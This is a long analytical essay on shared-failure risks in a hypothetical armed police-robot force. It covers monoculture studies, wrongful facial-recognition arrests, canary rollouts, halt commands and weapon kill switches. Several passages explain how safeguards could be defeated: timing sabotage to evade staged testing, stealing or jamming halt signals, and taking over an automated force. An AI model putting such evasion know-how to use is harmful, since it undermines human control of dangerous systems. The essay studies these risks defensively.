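Such algorithmic monoculture can lead to outcome homogenization, in which the same people get the same bad result from every decision-maker. In *Picking on the Same Person*, Bommasani, Creel and colleagues (2022) proposed measuring this by dividing the share of people whom every system fails by the share expected if the systems failed independently. A result of 1 means that errors overlap no more than chance would predict. For the five checkpoints with a shared model, the result is 0.01 / 0.01^5, or 100 million.

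This number measures how strongly errors fall on the same people, but it is a poor measure of how many people suffer. If the shared model wrongly stopped 10 per cent of people instead of 1 per cent, the number would drop to 10,000, even though ten times as many residents would be stopped at every checkpoint.

Bommasani and colleagues then tested whether sharing parts makes errors overlap. In one experiment, they trained models on American census records to predict whether people had a job, how their income compared with the poverty line and whether they had health insurance. They ran similar tests on German credit records. Models trained on exactly the same records generally failed the same individuals more often than models trained on different records of the same kind. The two groups of models had nearly identical error rates, so a buyer who looked only at accuracy would not have seen the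 difference.

Sharing a large ready-made model had mixed effects. Models for detecting earrings and necklaces in celebrity photographs erred together most when the researchers trained them from scratch on those photographs, and less when they built them on CLIP, which had already learned from a much larger collection of pictures. Bommasani and colleagues suspect that the models trained from scratch all learned the same quirks of a narrow set of photographs. A police force that trained its models only on its own arrest photographs might have this problem even if it avoided commercial models.

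Errors also overlapped more for individuals than for racial groups. An inspector who compared error rates between groups could therefore find nothing wrong and miss the nurse.

Toups, Bommasani and colleagues (2023), in *Ecosystem-level Analysis of Deployed Machine Learning Reveals Homogeneous Outcomes*, studied records of commercial services from companies including Google, Microsoft, Amazon and Baidu between 2020 and 2022. The services read facial expressions, recognised spoken commands or judged whether a text was positive or negative. The study compared three competing services on each of eleven test sets. The last two columns below follow from the error rates it reports.

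| Test set | Error rate of the best service | All three wrong | Expected if independent | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Facial expressions (EXPW) | 27.2% | 18.1% | 3.6% | About 5 |
| Positive or negative texts (WAIMAI) | 11.0% | 6.5% | 0.3% | About 22 |
| Spoken commands (AMNIST) | 1.5% | 0.2% | 0.001% | About 200 |

On every test set, all three services failed together more often than would be expected by chance. They often did so about half as often as the best service failed. In those cases, someone the best service got wrong had a roughly even chance of getting a correct answer from at least one of the other two.

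Some of these cases were hard for people too, who disagreed more about the facial expressions that all three services misread. But the services also failed together on some pictures that nearly everyone read the same way, and Toups and colleagues had no trouble labelling a random sample of the failures. They could not test how much the companies' shared data or methods contributed, because the companies reveal so little about their systems.

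People can share errors too. Toups and colleagues compared two medical models with two dermatologists on 656 pictures of skin lesions, and the dermatologists' errors overlapped more than the models' did. However, the models failed together most on the darkest skin, where their rate of shared failure was 8.2 percentage points higher than independent errors would produce, compared with 1.5 points lower on the lightest skin. The dermatologists' shared errors did not differ significantly by skin tone. Two doctors and two models are a very small sample, but the result is a reason not to assume that human officers would correctly judge everyone whom a machine gets wrong.

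None of these services identified wanted people, and the records are several years old. Newer work has found that language models from different companies also share wrong answers. *When Shippers Become Algorithms* (2026) describes a freight market run by language models, which agreed to an extreme degree on the first day. Whether they kept agreeing depended on the market's institutions, since prices, capacities and ratings responded to what the models did. The rules around the checkpoints could matter in the same way. The nurse's problem will get worse if the robots treat each earlier stop as grounds for suspicion, but it may disappear within a day if they take account of an officer's recorded decision to release her.

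### When one mistake is enough

Philosophers have mostly discussed this harm in connection with jobs and loans. Creel and Hellman (2022) argue in *The Algorithmic Leviathan* that a single arbitrary decision usually wrongs nobody. An employer who interviews only people with purple shoelaces is foolish, but has no general duty to applicants to choose well. (Racial discrimination is wrong for other reasons.) But when the same software, or different software trained on the same data, shuts somebody out of most jobs or loans, the damage to that person's life is serious enough to need a justification, which an arbitrary rule cannot supply.

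Their argument needs some changes before it applies to a police force. Creel and Hellman note that in criminal justice, other rights already protect people from arbitrary decisions. One wrongful arrest is therefore a wrong whether or not any other machine would repeat it. A shared model does further harm by repeating the mistake and by removing the person's chance of a different decision. A rejected job applicant can try another employer, but asking for another officer would not help the nurse if every officer is a robot with the same model.

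The remedy is harder to apply to checkpoints. Creel and Hellman suggest choosing at random among several similarly accurate models for each decision, so that someone whom one model misjudges still has a chance with another. This works for jobs because an applicant needs only one employer to accept her, but the nurse needs all five checkpoints to let her through. Random choice would save most of the 10,000 people from being stopped at every checkpoint, but about 49,000 people would each be wrongly stopped by at least one robot.

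Whether that is an improvement depends on what happens at a stop. If a stop takes ten minutes, spreading the delays is probably fairer than making the same people late every day. If every wrongful stop ended in a shooting, variety among the models would make the harm worse, because independent errors would kill nearly five times as many people as the shared error.

Variety is more useful if the models have to agree before a robot acts, like the paired programs that check each other before firing. If two models erred independently, a checkpoint that required both to agree would wrongly stop one person in 10,000 instead of one in 100. But in the commercial tests, requiring all three services to agree might have removed only about half of the best service's errors, which would still help a great deal at an armed checkpoint.

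Hedden and Raghavan (2026), in *Algorithmic Monoculture and its Critics*, doubt that monoculture excludes more people than varied algorithms do. If 90 firms each hire one of 100 candidates, ten people will be left without a job whether or not the firms share an algorithm. They accept that this changes if each firm hires everyone who scores above a fixed threshold, because varied algorithms would then give more people at least one job. Checkpoints are closer to the second case, because a robot stops everyone whose match score is high enough, not a fixed number of people. Varied algorithms would therefore subject more people to at least one wrongful stop.

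### Arrests of the wrong person

Wrongful arrests in the United States show how much damage one false match can do. In July 2025, US Marshals in Tennessee arrested Angela Lipps, a 50-year-old grandmother, at gunpoint over bank thefts in Fargo, North Dakota. Police had searched for the face on the thief's fake identity card using Clearview AI's software, which suggested Lipps. Biometric Update's *False FRT match prompts lawsuit from Tennessee woman* reports that, according to her lawsuit, she had never been to North Dakota, about 1,200 miles away. She spent nearly six months in jail before prosecutors dropped the charges, and she lost her home and her car.

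Fargo's then police chief later admitted mistakes. According to Origo's *Hat hónapig volt börtönben egy nagymama egy MI-alapú arcfelismerő tévedése miatt* (2026), his officers had wrongly believed that the software had also analysed the banks' security footage. The software had examined only the photograph on the fake card, and that photograph does not show who used the card.

The lawsuit says that another force, the West Fargo police, looked at the same match but declined to seek charges because nothing else supported it, according to Attack of the Fanboy's *How did an AI facial recognition match land a Tennessee grandmother*, which cites Fox News. That was the right decision, but it did not help Lipps, because one force was enough to have her arrested.

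Witnesses may not provide an independent check either. Police in Florida arrested Robert Dillon after facial recognition software gave his photograph a 93 per cent similarity score. One sheriff's office runs the system and another uses it, according to Biometric Update's *Wrongful arrest based on false FRT match sparks lawsuit from Florida man*. The article says the police pointed out that two witnesses had also picked Dillon from a group of similar photographs. But the software matched Dillon because he looked like the suspect, so people who had seen the suspect were quite likely to pick him too.

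St Louis police searched for a man whose hood and medical mask partly hid his forehead and mouth. Biometric Update's *Amazon Rekognition faces scrutiny in false arrest lawsuit* describes how facial recognition software returned several candidates, including Christopher Gatlin, whom nobody had suspected before. The victim had a brain injury and had repeatedly said he could not remember his attackers. He first leaned towards another man's photograph, then chose Gatlin's after an officer encouraged him to consider features such as complexion. Gatlin spent about 17 months in jail.

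Large collections of photographs make such coincidences more likely. The St Louis system searched more than 250,000 photographs. If software wrongly matched a picture with one stranger in 100,000, each search of that size would return two or three innocent people on average, even if the culprit was not in the collection.

False matches may also affect some groups more than others. In a legal brief in *Ohio v. Tolbert*, Kessler, Gilbert and Levenson argue that false-match rates differ by race, and Biometric Update notes that most of the people American police have wrongly identified in this way are Black. An average can hide a large difference. If the checkpoints wrongly stopped 5 per cent of one-tenth of the population and about 0.56 per cent of everyone else, the overall rate would still be 1 per cent, but half of the people wrongly stopped would come from that tenth.

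By September 2026 there were at least 16 known wrongful arrests after a false match, according to Clare Garvie of the Policing Project, quoted in Attack of the Fanboy. The real number is probably higher, because police sometimes avoid recording that they used AI, according to a lawyer at the American Civil Liberties Union. These cases are good evidence that officers trust false matches too readily, but weaker evidence that every system misidentifies the same person, because a single false match was enough to start each of the cases described above.

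### Is a shared error easier to correct?

A shared error may be easier to fix than the private prejudices of thousands of officers. Hedden and Raghavan argue that monoculture could make discrimination easier to detect and remove, because the results follow directly from a single algorithm. An inspector could run the nurse's photograph through the robots' model and see the false match within minutes. Engineers could then correct all 2,000 robots on the same day. A police chief with 2,000 prejudiced officers would have to identify them one at a time and retrain or dismiss each one.

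The nurse would also have better evidence than most victims of prejudice. She could not easily show that a stop by a single officer was more than bad luck, but chance is not a believable explanation if five checkpoints stop her every morning. The robots' records would show that they matched her to the same wanted woman, with the same score, each time.

However, a better model may still get her wrong. Toups and colleagues examined what happened when commercial services became more accurate. Cases that both competitors also got wrong made up 27 per cent of the errors a service could have corrected, but on average only 10 per cent of the errors it did correct. In one year an Amazon service corrected 78 such errors but made 78 new ones on other cases that its competitors also got wrong. A manufacturer could therefore announce a lower error rate every year without helping the people whom every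 machine gets wrong. An instruction to ignore that particular match would help the nurse more than a general improvement.

Toups and colleagues also point out that companies usually cannot see when their competitors have failed the same person, and that none is responsible for the combined result. This is less of a problem in a homogeneous force, because one owner can see every stop if they choose to look.

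In the American cases, much of the pressure came from outside the police. In November 2026 a federal judge in Kentucky let Alain Vizcay Osorio sue a detective over his arrest for cheque fraud. ID Tech's *Judge Lets Wrongful-Arrest Suit Over Face Recognition Match Proceed* (2026) reports that the judge ruled the constitution forbids arrests "based on nothing more than an uncorroborated conclusion by AI". After the Lipps case became public, Fargo's police banned the way they had used the software. Detroit changed its practice after police arrested Porcha Woodruff, who was eight months pregnant, for a carjacking she had not committed. A judge still dismissed her lawsuit, according to Insurance Journal's *Judge Dismisses Lawsuit Against Detroit Officer in Facial Recognition Arrest* (2025).

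A ruler who controls the courts and the press could keep the robots' records secret and ignore the nurse's complaint. He would face little pressure to do otherwise, because 99 per cent of residents would pass the checkpoints without trouble and might assume the robots had good reason to stop her. He could also add a critic's face to the wanted list and blame the software if anyone asked.

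## How far can staged updates and halt commands limit the harm?

If engineers correct the nurse's false match on all 2,000 robots in a day, any mistake in the correction also reaches all 2,000. A staged rollout reduces this risk by sending the update to larger and larger groups of robots, with a check before each step. If a fault still gets through, the police need a halt command, which is an order or built-in rule that makes robots stop at once. Software companies have used staged rollouts for years, but nobody has yet had to halt a city's armed robots.

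### A staged rollout, step by step

Suppose the manufacturer has written a new version of the robots' software and tested it on simulated streets, then on a few robots with unloaded guns. *Safe Software Deployment* (2024), a guide from the American agencies CISA and FBI and Australia's ACSC, also advises companies to use new software themselves before customers get it. The manufacturer could run the new version for a week on the robots that guard its own factory.

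The city then installs the new version on a canary group of 100 robots and leaves the old one on the other 1,900. Google's *Canarying Releases* shows how this limits the damage. If a faulty version of a website fails 20 per cent of requests, but only 5 per cent of visitors get it, 1 per cent of all requests fail. Google advises comparing the two groups over the same period. If the city instead compared the whole force before and after an update, it might mistake an ordinary difference between Sunday and Monday for a fault.

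The police have to choose which measures to watch. Google suggests a dozen at most, starting with clear signs of trouble such as crashes. For the robots, these might include restarts, lost radio contact, wrongful stops and how often a robot aims its gun. If the limits on these measures are too strict, the system will raise so many false alarms that staff ignore it, but if they are too loose, a bad version will pass.

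If the 100 robots aim their guns twice as often as the rest, the city stops the rollout and restores the old version. If nothing looks wrong after the waiting time, the new version goes to 300 robots, then 1,000, then all 2,000, with a pause at each step.

This comparison can miss old faults. Google's tool for the job, described in *Canary Analysis Service* (2018), checks whether the new version is meaningfully worse than the old one and does not try to establish that either is healthy. If both versions mistake the nurse for the wanted woman, the new one will pass.

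Staging an update also means that some people receive it before others and are the first exposed to any flaw. Cloudflare, which carries traffic for many websites, starts with customers who pay nothing, according to its *Code Orange* (2026). A city might likewise start in the district whose residents are least able to complain. Those residents would risk being shot, a far more serious harm than the broken web page that Cloudflare's free customers risk.

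### The chance of catching a fault

If each robot has a probability p of showing a fault on any given day, and n robots run the new version for d days, the chance that the fault appears at least once is

1 − (1 − p)^(nd)

If p is 0.001 and there are 100 robots, the chance is about 10 per cent after one day and 63 per cent after ten. The city would have to wait 30 days for the chance to reach 95 per cent.

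Canary groups are much better at catching faults that appear immediately. CrowdStrike's faulty file crashed computers as soon as they used it, so p was close to 1 and a few test machines would almost certainly have revealed the fault.

The formula assumes the robots show the fault independently, which is often wrong for a common-mode flaw. Suppose a fault appears only in rain, and it rains on one day in ten. The whole canary group is exposed to rain on the same days, so the chance of catching the fault is 10 per cent after one day and about 65 per cent after ten, whether the group has 100 robots or 1,000.

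Suppose the fault appears only when a hostile crowd surrounds a robot. Such crowds never form in a quiet district, so p is zero there, and the formula gives zero for any number of robots and days. A month without faults there would be no evidence of how the robots will behave at a riot. Google similarly warns that performance faults typically appear only under heavy load.

Google itself had an outage of this kind in June 2025. According to ITPro's *Google pins weekend outage on "unexercised" feature*, the company had released new code region by region without trouble, but the faulty part never ran during that rollout because it needed a particular policy change to trigger it. Google's incident report, quoted in Willison (2025), dates the new feature to 29 May and the policy change to 12 June.

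The city could put its canary robots in the main square, where protests happen. But if there are protests on four days a year, a 30-day trial has only about a 28 per cent chance of including one. And if the robots have the fault, the police will discover it when the robots shoot people. At the rate in the earlier example, 100 faulty robots would fire at about 50 people in five minutes. That would still be a massacre, though a much smaller one than if the whole force fired at 1,000 people.

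A safer method is to run the new version without letting it control the robot. The old software stays in control while the new version receives the same camera images, and engineers record what the new version would have done. Google calls this teeing, and warns that it does not adequately reveal the risks in systems where each action affects what happens next. A crowd reacts to what a robot does, so a recording of a calm encounter cannot show how the new version would have handled a panic caused by its own first mistake. The city could also hire actors to play a hostile crowd around unarmed robots, though they might not behave like real rioters.

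None of this does much against an intruder who delays the effect of a harmful change until every robot has installed it.

### What companies changed after their outages

CrowdStrike's *Executive Summary* (2024) lists the company's remedies. CrowdStrike wrote automated tests for every existing type of pattern, added a check on the number of fields, and changed the software so it could no longer read past the end of the list. New files now must pass through successive groups of computers, and customers have more control over when they receive them. The company also hired two outside firms to review its code and release process.

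Unlike some of these remedies, the change to the software does not depend on somebody noticing a problem in time. Even if a bad file reached every computer, that particular mistake could no longer crash them. The robots could have similar protection. If their software had rejected any firing threshold below 95 per cent, the engineer who entered 0.99 instead of 99 would have seen an error message, and nobody would have been shot.

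The Stack reported complaints that CrowdStrike's full analysis explained the technical mistakes but not how the organisation came to make them. One critic wondered why nobody had loaded the file onto a real Windows computer.

Staged rollouts can also fail. *Azure Front Door* (Tiwari, Srivastava and Chawla, 2025) describes two outages in October 2025 at a Microsoft service that directs web traffic. In one, the safeguards blocked a set of bad settings, but staff bypassed the safeguards while cleaning up by hand. In the other, bad settings passed every health check because the crash they caused came later. By then, the system had saved them as its "last known good" copy, which it was supposed to restore in an emergency.

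Microsoft responded by making each server process new settings immediately, so that a crash shows within ten seconds. It also slowed the spread of new settings, which had taken five to ten minutes, to about 45 minutes. Tiwari and colleagues describe a further safeguard called Food Taster, a separate process on each server that loads new settings before the rest of the server does. A robot with a similar safeguard would be much harder to crash with a damaged file, but the safeguard would not catch a wrong list of targets, because the list would load normally.

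Returning to an old version can also be dangerous, because it may bring back a flaw that the new one repaired. MITRE's *Firmware Rollback Protections* recommends that devices refuse older built-in software once they have confirmed that the new software works. But the owner then cannot go back if a fault appears a month later.

*Design for Recovery*, by Joyner, McCune and colleagues, describes a compromise used by Google's engineers. Suppose version 7 of the robots' software has a security flaw and version 8 repairs it. Robots with version 8 can still return to version 7, in case the repair is faulty. Once version 8 has proved reliable, the manufacturer releases version 9, which permanently blocks version 7. Until then, an intruder who can send the robots back to version 7 can use the old flaw.

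### Fast repairs and cautious updates

A slow rollout protects the force from a bad update, but it leaves known flaws unfixed for longer. While the canary group tests a repair, the other 1,900 robots still have the flaw, and the repair may reveal that flaw to an attacker. A fast rollout fixes the flaw sooner but exposes every robot to any mistakes in the repair.

Whether a city should try an update on part of the force before installing it everywhere depends on how likely an attack is. Suppose an update has a 0.5 per cent chance of containing a disastrous fault, and a ten-day trial would catch it 63 per cent of the time. The trial then lowers the risk of a disaster across the force by about 0.3 percentage points. If the chance of an attack through the unrepaired flaw is one in 10,000 a day, waiting ten days adds about 0.1 points of risk, so the city should wait. It should hurry if hackers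 are already using the flaw and the chance is 2 per cent a day, because waiting would then add about 18 points. If an attack and a bad update would be equally harmful, the two risks balance when the chance of an attack is about one in 3,000 a day. In practice the city would have to guess how likely an attack or a faulty update is.

A short trial can be worthwhile even in an emergency. On 5 December 2025 Cloudflare was hurrying to protect its customers from a serious flaw in React, a popular tool for building websites. Cloudflare (2025) reports that engineers released one change gradually but used a faster system to switch off an internal testing tool. The second change reached every server within seconds and triggered a bug that had gone unnoticed for years. About 28 per cent of the web traffic Cloudflare handles failed for about 25 minutes. Automatic alerts came three minutes after the change,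 so a ten-minute trial on a few servers would probably have caught the bug.

Cloudflare has since moved most of its settings changes to staged rollouts. According to Cloudflare (2026), a change made as part of that work caused an outage on 20 February. The change was meant to replace a risky manual task with a safer automatic one.

A city could settle most of the conflict by agreeing on rules before an emergency. A repair would count as urgent only if two officials from different departments agreed and there was evidence that someone was using the flaw or that a working exploit was public. Even an urgent repair would first run for an hour on a canary group that included every hardware version. The update would contain only the repair, so nobody could use it to add a new list of targets or change the firing threshold. The update system would enforce these rules itself, because staff under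 pressure may bypass such rules, as Microsoft's staff did.

Urgent repairs should also go out through the ordinary update system. Joyner and colleagues recommend building a system that can work as fast as anyone might ever need, then limiting its speed for everyday use. In an emergency, engineers only have to raise the limit on a system they use all the time, rather than rely on a separate one that might fail when they need it.

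If even an hour seems too long, the city could lock the guns on unrepaired robots and send human officers to the most dangerous places. An intruder could still exploit the flaw, but the robots would be unable to fire. This works only if the lock does not depend on the flawed software and the city still employs enough officers.

Another option is to keep some robots one version behind. A reserve of 200 would survive a bad update to the other 1,800. However, CISA, the FBI and ACSC warn that staying on older versions can leave customers without critical fixes, and a reserve that an intruder could easily take over would be of little use.

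### Ways to stop a robot

A city could stop its robots in several ways, and each depends on different things still working.

| Type of halt | If communications fail | If the robot's main software is corrupted |
|---|---|---|
| Remote order | The order never arrives | The robot may ignore it |
| Permission that lapses unless headquarters renews it | The robot stops when the permission runs out | Works only if a separate part checks the permission |
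| Switch on the robot | Works if someone can reach it | Works if it cuts the power directly |
| Small magazine | Works | Works, but only after the robot has fired every round |
| Limit on area | Works if the robot can tell where it is | A software boundary may fail, but a wall or small battery still works |

Defense One's *Keeping Killer Robots on a Tight Leash* points out that a software kill switch is useful only if the communications links work and the weapon still responds to commands. After the Patriot shootings of 2003, the operators could disable the system to prevent more deaths because they were standing next to it. Disabling a robot in a riot would be harder, because someone would have to walk up to it while it was shooting people. If the switch on the robot was easy to find, protesters could use it too.

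Headquarters can stop robots without contacting them if their permission to fire expires unless renewed. Suppose headquarters renews each robot's permission every ten minutes, at staggered times. If the robots malfunction and headquarters stops renewing, they keep firing for five minutes on average, long enough to fire at about 1,000 people. With hourly permissions they would fire at about 6,000 people, and with one-minute permissions about 100. But a robot with a one-minute permission cannot fire if it loses contact for more than a minute, so anyone with a radio jammer could disarm every robot in range.

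The robot also needs a reliable clock. If it takes the time from a network, someone who controls the network could set the clock back and keep an old permission valid. Joyner and colleagues recommend that systems avoid relying on the time of day where possible. An internal timer that counts the minutes since the last renewal would be harder to manipulate.

Limits on ammunition work even if every other safeguard has failed. Giving each robot five rounds instead of 20 would cut the number of people the force could fire at from 40,000 to 10,000. But it would not slow the firing in the first few minutes, when most people have not yet had time to run.

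Several of these methods work best with a small separate circuit between the robot's main computer and its gun. The circuit would check the permission and the timer, and cut power to the trigger if either check failed. No update could change the circuit, so a bad file or an intruder in the update channel could not switch it off. But engineers could not remotely repair a flaw in the circuit either, so the flaw would last until technicians had replaced the part in every robot.

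A halt command also needs testing in the conditions where people will use it. Cloudflare's December outage began when engineers used a kill switch. According to the company, they had used it many times to turn off misbehaving rules and followed the proper procedure that day, but they had never applied it to the type of rule they were turning off. Similarly, a halt command that stops a parked robot might crash one that is aiming its gun.

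The people who issue a halt command also need to be able to log in. Cloudflare says that during its outages of November and December 2025, its own security systems kept staff from the tools they needed to fix the problem. It has since built backup access to 18 important services and run a drill with more than 200 staff. If the imagined city's police used the robots' recognition model to check who was allowed into the control room, one faulty update could both set off the robots and lock out the officers trying to stop them.

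### When stopping does harm

Stopping a robot can itself cause harm, depending on where it is and what it is doing. It might be blocking an ambulance, as robotaxis have done, standing between two hostile crowds, holding someone down, or guarding a prison whose inmates would notice within minutes that it had stopped. If all 2,000 robots stop at once, the city also loses its police, and few human officers may be left to take over.

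Cloudflare distinguishes three ways a system can respond when it cannot read new settings. It can "fail stale" by continuing with the last settings that worked, "fail open" by continuing with reduced functions, or "fail closed" by refusing to continue. Cloudflare prefers old settings where it has them. Otherwise it chooses case by case, because a website without one of its security checks may be better than no website.

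A robot's parts can respond to a fault in different ways. If its new settings are damaged, its wheels could keep using the old ones so that it can move off the road, and its microphone and radio could keep working so that people nearby can call for help. The gun should lock, because a robot that cannot fire is usually less dangerous than one that fires by mistake. Locking it could do more harm in some cases, such as when a gunman is in a school and no human officer is nearby, but these are probably rarer than faults that make it unsafe to leave the guns working.

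Disarming the robots but leaving them mobile would not remove every danger, because an intruder who took over a patrol car might run people over with it. The police would therefore need one command that locks the guns and another that stops everything, and someone would have to decide within seconds which to use.

### Whoever takes the halt command can disarm the force

A halt command that can stop all 2,000 robots is itself a common-mode flaw. A dissident, a criminal or a foreign state that steals the key can disarm the force with one message. A plotter who already controlled a few of the robots could use the command to stop the rest, as in Davidson's example of a coup with 10 per cent of an automated force.

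Designers can limit the harm from a stolen halt key by sending halt commands through a separate channel that can carry only an order to stop. A thief could then stop the robots but not take control of them. If halt commands travel through the update channel instead, the same key may let the thief change the robots' targets.

Servers face a similar danger. Administrators need to be able to quickly send servers a list of stolen login credentials to cancel, but an intruder could send a list that cancels everybody's. Joyner and colleagues suggest that each server refuse any list that cancels its own credentials. A list that named every server would then have no effect, and at least half of the servers would still work after the most damaging list an intruder could send. A robot cannot have quite the same protection, because a halt command is useless if the robot can refuse it.

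The city could instead divide the command among four keys, each of which stops a quarter of the force. If each key has a 10 per cent chance of being stolen in a year, and thefts are independent, the chance of losing the whole force falls from 10 per cent to one in 10,000, but the chance of losing at least a quarter rises to about 34 per cent. An accident also becomes harder to stop, because four people have to act. If each has a 90 per cent chance of responding within five minutes, the chance that all four do is about 66 per cent.

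If accidents are the main concern, a city should let one official stop every robot but require several to restart them. A ruler who worries mostly about sabotage might instead require several officials to order a halt and let one restart the robots.

### Would a ruler want these safeguards?

A ruler who fears dissidents has a reason not to install a halt command, since they could steal it. But he also has reason to fear his own force. If a general took over the robots, a halt command might be the only thing that could save the ruler. He would probably want one that only he could use, on a channel the general did not know about. He would be less keen on switches that protesters could reach, or on permissions that expire quickly, since anyone with a jammer could block their renewal.

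A ruler might also make the robots' permission to operate lapse unless he renewed it himself each day. Anyone who killed or arrested him would then inherit a force that stopped within a day, which might deter his colleagues from trying. But a serious illness could also stop the force, and dissidents would only have to keep him away from the keys he uses to renew the permission. These are guesses based on a ruler's incentives, because no ruler has yet had such a force.

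The ruler has much less reason to hesitate over staged rollouts. A canary group that catches an accidental fault will also catch a dissident's crude sabotage, which would stop only the 100 robots in that group and leave him the other 1,900. Quick recovery helps him even more. During Microsoft's October outages, reloading the settings took about four and a half hours, and Tiwari and colleagues describe plans to cut recovery to less than ten minutes. If the ruler's engineers could restart his robots that fast, the opposition would have almost no time to take power.

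Staged updates can also help a ruler's opponents. If he tests every security fix for ten days, a dissident with a working exploit has at least ten more days to use it on most of the force. A ruler who often faces attacks might shorten the trials, which would put residents at greater risk from a bad update.

Small magazines, switches on the robots and limits on where they can go would protect residents from accidents and also restrain the ruler. If each robot carried only five rounds, his force could kill fewer people in a deliberate massacre. But he can leave these limits out when he orders the robots. If he inherits robots with these limits from a democracy, he can have technicians fit larger magazines and remove the switches.

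## Should such forces be built so that others can switch them off?

A government that buys armed robots while it still answers to voters could give other people the power to stop the robots. The supreme court, parliament, the manufacturer or an allied country might hold a code that locks every robot's gun, and use it if a later ruler turned the robots on his own people. This would be deliberate access, a way to enter a system or switch it off that its makers build in on purpose. Critics usually call it a backdoor.

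People who value shared flaws as a check on tyranny have some reason to prefer a built-in off switch. Anyone who finds an accidental flaw can use it, and the next update may remove it. With a built-in switch, the public can choose who has the power to stop the force. But the ruler and foreign spies also know about the switch from the start.

### Kill switches for exported weapons

In 2014 the armed group ISIS captured the Iraqi city of Mosul, along with American-supplied tanks, helicopters and other equipment from three Iraqi divisions. The United States then carried out air strikes against forces using weapons it had supplied. In response, the law professor Jonathan Zittrain's *The Case for Kill Switches in Military Weaponry*, published that year in Scientific American, suggested giving such weapons an expiry date. A tank would work after that date only if it received a coded renewal signal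 from a satellite. The sender would transmit the signal routinely but withhold it if someone stole the tank. Zittrain compared this to the devices that stop American nuclear weapons from working without the right codes.

Zittrain considered three possible holders of the switch. If the country that bought the weapons held it, Iraq could have disabled the tanks that ISIS took, but nobody could have stopped Iraq from misusing them. If the supplier held it, weapons would become a service instead of a product, and he accepted that many buyers would go elsewhere. If the United Nations Security Council held it, a veto would usually prevent its use, though the council might agree about a group as widely hated as ISIS.

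Zittrain worried that an enemy might hack the switch. He also thought that countries might export more weapons if they believed they could disable them later, which would leave the world worse off if buyers found a way round the switch. Readers commenting on *Kill Switches for Weapons* (Schneier, 2014), a blog post about the proposal, were harsher. One thought that adding a new way to hack a weapon was riskier than losing the weapon to the enemy. Another objected to missiles that use GPS to work only in one country, because a GPS jammer cost as little as a couple of hundred dollars.

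A switch also needs a communications link, which a tank on a battlefield may not have. Zittrain pointed out in Popular Science's *Should Tanks Be More Like iPhones?* that remotely piloted drones already rely on a link to a distant base. Most police robots would have such a link too, so a switch would be easier to add to them than to a tank.

### What happened to Ukraine's satellite links

Many of the Ukrainian army's drones use Starlink, a satellite network controlled by Elon Musk's company SpaceX, or its military version, Starshield. On the night of 14 October 2026, Ukrainian users found that devices moving faster than about 160 kilometres an hour lost their connection, according to Sega's *Мъск пак ограничи Starshield за Украйна* (2026). Ukraine's defence ministry said on 24 October that the service was working normally at more than 400 kilometres an hour, but the limit returned in November.

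Digi24's *Starlink se confruntă din nou cu restricții în Ucraina* (2026) quotes President Volodymyr Zelensky as saying that Ukrainian interceptors could no longer fly fast enough to catch Russia's jet-powered drones, and that some Russian strikes had therefore got through. Military sources cited in UA.News' *Disruptions to Starshield's operations could make it harder to repel* (2026) said the army was also losing more of its own drones and cancelling some missions.

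It is unclear who imposed the limit. ČT24's *Systém Starshield na Ukrajině opět plně funguje, píší média* reports that after the October disruption, Musk said the American government owned and controlled Starshield, while an unnamed American official denied that the administration was involved. Sega reports that Musk later accepted part of the responsibility, and that Ukrainian officials told the *Financial Times* they believed the November limit was meant to pressure Kyiv during talks with Russia and the United States.

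If the officials are right, someone used control over an army's equipment to influence a negotiation, not to protect civilians. Most of the evidence comes from the Ukrainian side, and a communications service differs from a switch built into a weapon. Still, a government offered robots that a foreign supplier could switch off would have to consider that the supplier might do so for its own reasons. That risk might lead a democracy facing an invasion, as well as a dictator, to refuse such robots.

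### Thirty years of argument over encryption

Governments and computer scientists have long argued about another kind of deliberate access, which lets the police read encrypted messages. In 1993 the American government proposed the Clipper chip to encrypt telephone calls. Two government agencies would each hold half of every chip's key, and the police could obtain both halves with legal authorisation. Each call would carry a block of data that identified the chip and helped the police decrypt it.

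In *Protocol Failure in the Escrowed Encryption Standard* (1994), the computer scientist Matt Blaze described a way he had found round this. The receiving chip used a 16-bit checksum, a short number calculated from the data, to test whether the block was genuine. A random block had a one-in-65,536 chance of passing, and Blaze's test equipment took about 42 minutes on average to find one that did. A caller who sent that block could use the government's encryption while leaving the police with useless data. Few people bought the chip, and the government gave up on it within a few years.

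In 2015 Harold Abelson and 14 other security experts made the general case against such access in *Keys Under Doormats*. They argued that it would force companies to abandon good practices, such as destroying each key after use so that a thief cannot read old messages. They said it would also make systems more complicated, and so more likely to contain mistakes, and that whoever stored the keys would become a target for hackers. They also asked which governments should have access, since a company that gave it to one country would find it hard to refuse others. One of their examples was from Greece, where unknown intruders used a telephone network's built-in wiretapping functions in 2004 and 2005 to listen to about 100 people, including the prime minister.

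Weakened encryption can also go unnoticed for decades. TETRA is a radio standard from the 1990s that police forces and armies in many countries use. In 2023 the Dutch security company Midnight Blue revealed that TEA1, one of TETRA's ciphers, secretly reduced an 80-bit key to 32 bits. That cut the number of possible keys from about a trillion trillion to about four billion, which an ordinary laptop could search in about a minute. TETRA's standards body denied that this was a backdoor and said that export rules had limited the cipher's strength. Whatever the reason for the weakness, anyone who found it could exploit it.

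American law requires telephone companies to make wiretapping possible when a court allows it. In 2024 American officials said that Chinese state hackers, known as Salt Typhoon, had broken into several of these companies and copied some of the information that the police had requested under court orders. China denied involvement. The wiretapping systems gave the hackers something valuable to take, though they were not necessarily how the hackers got in.

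### The British order to Apple

Apple's Advanced Data Protection keeps the keys to a customer's online backups on the customer's devices, so Apple cannot read the backups. In January 2025 the British government secretly ordered Apple to provide access, and Apple withdrew the feature from Britain the next month. The tribunal that hears such cases proceeded on "assumed facts" under which the order covered iCloud users worldwide, according to Computer Weekly's *Home Office ‘backdoor’ seeks worldwide access to Apple iCloud users’ data*. The police would still have needed a warrant for particular targets.

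The American government objected, and in August its intelligence chief announced that Britain had agreed to drop the demand for Americans' data (JURIST's *UK withdraws Apple data access mandate amidst pressure from US*). In September Britain issued a second order, limited to British users. A lawyer at the campaign group Privacy International argued in City AM's *UK orders Apple to give access to encrypted iCloud backups* that if Apple breaks the encryption for Britain, "it breaks it for everyone".

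The campaign group Liberty (2026) said in August that Apple had brought a second complaint. On 19 November the tribunal confirmed for the first time that the government had served Apple with a notice, as Martin (2026) reports in *UK court confirms British government served Apple with secret encryption notice*. It will hold a hearing in the first half of 2027 on whether the notice was lawful. The government says that judges can already authorise searches of a criminal's home or car, and that online data should be no different. British customers still cannot use the feature, according to TechRadar's *'A victory for privacy:' UK forced to confirm Apple’s encryption backdoor order*.

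### Is a stop order like a key to private messages?

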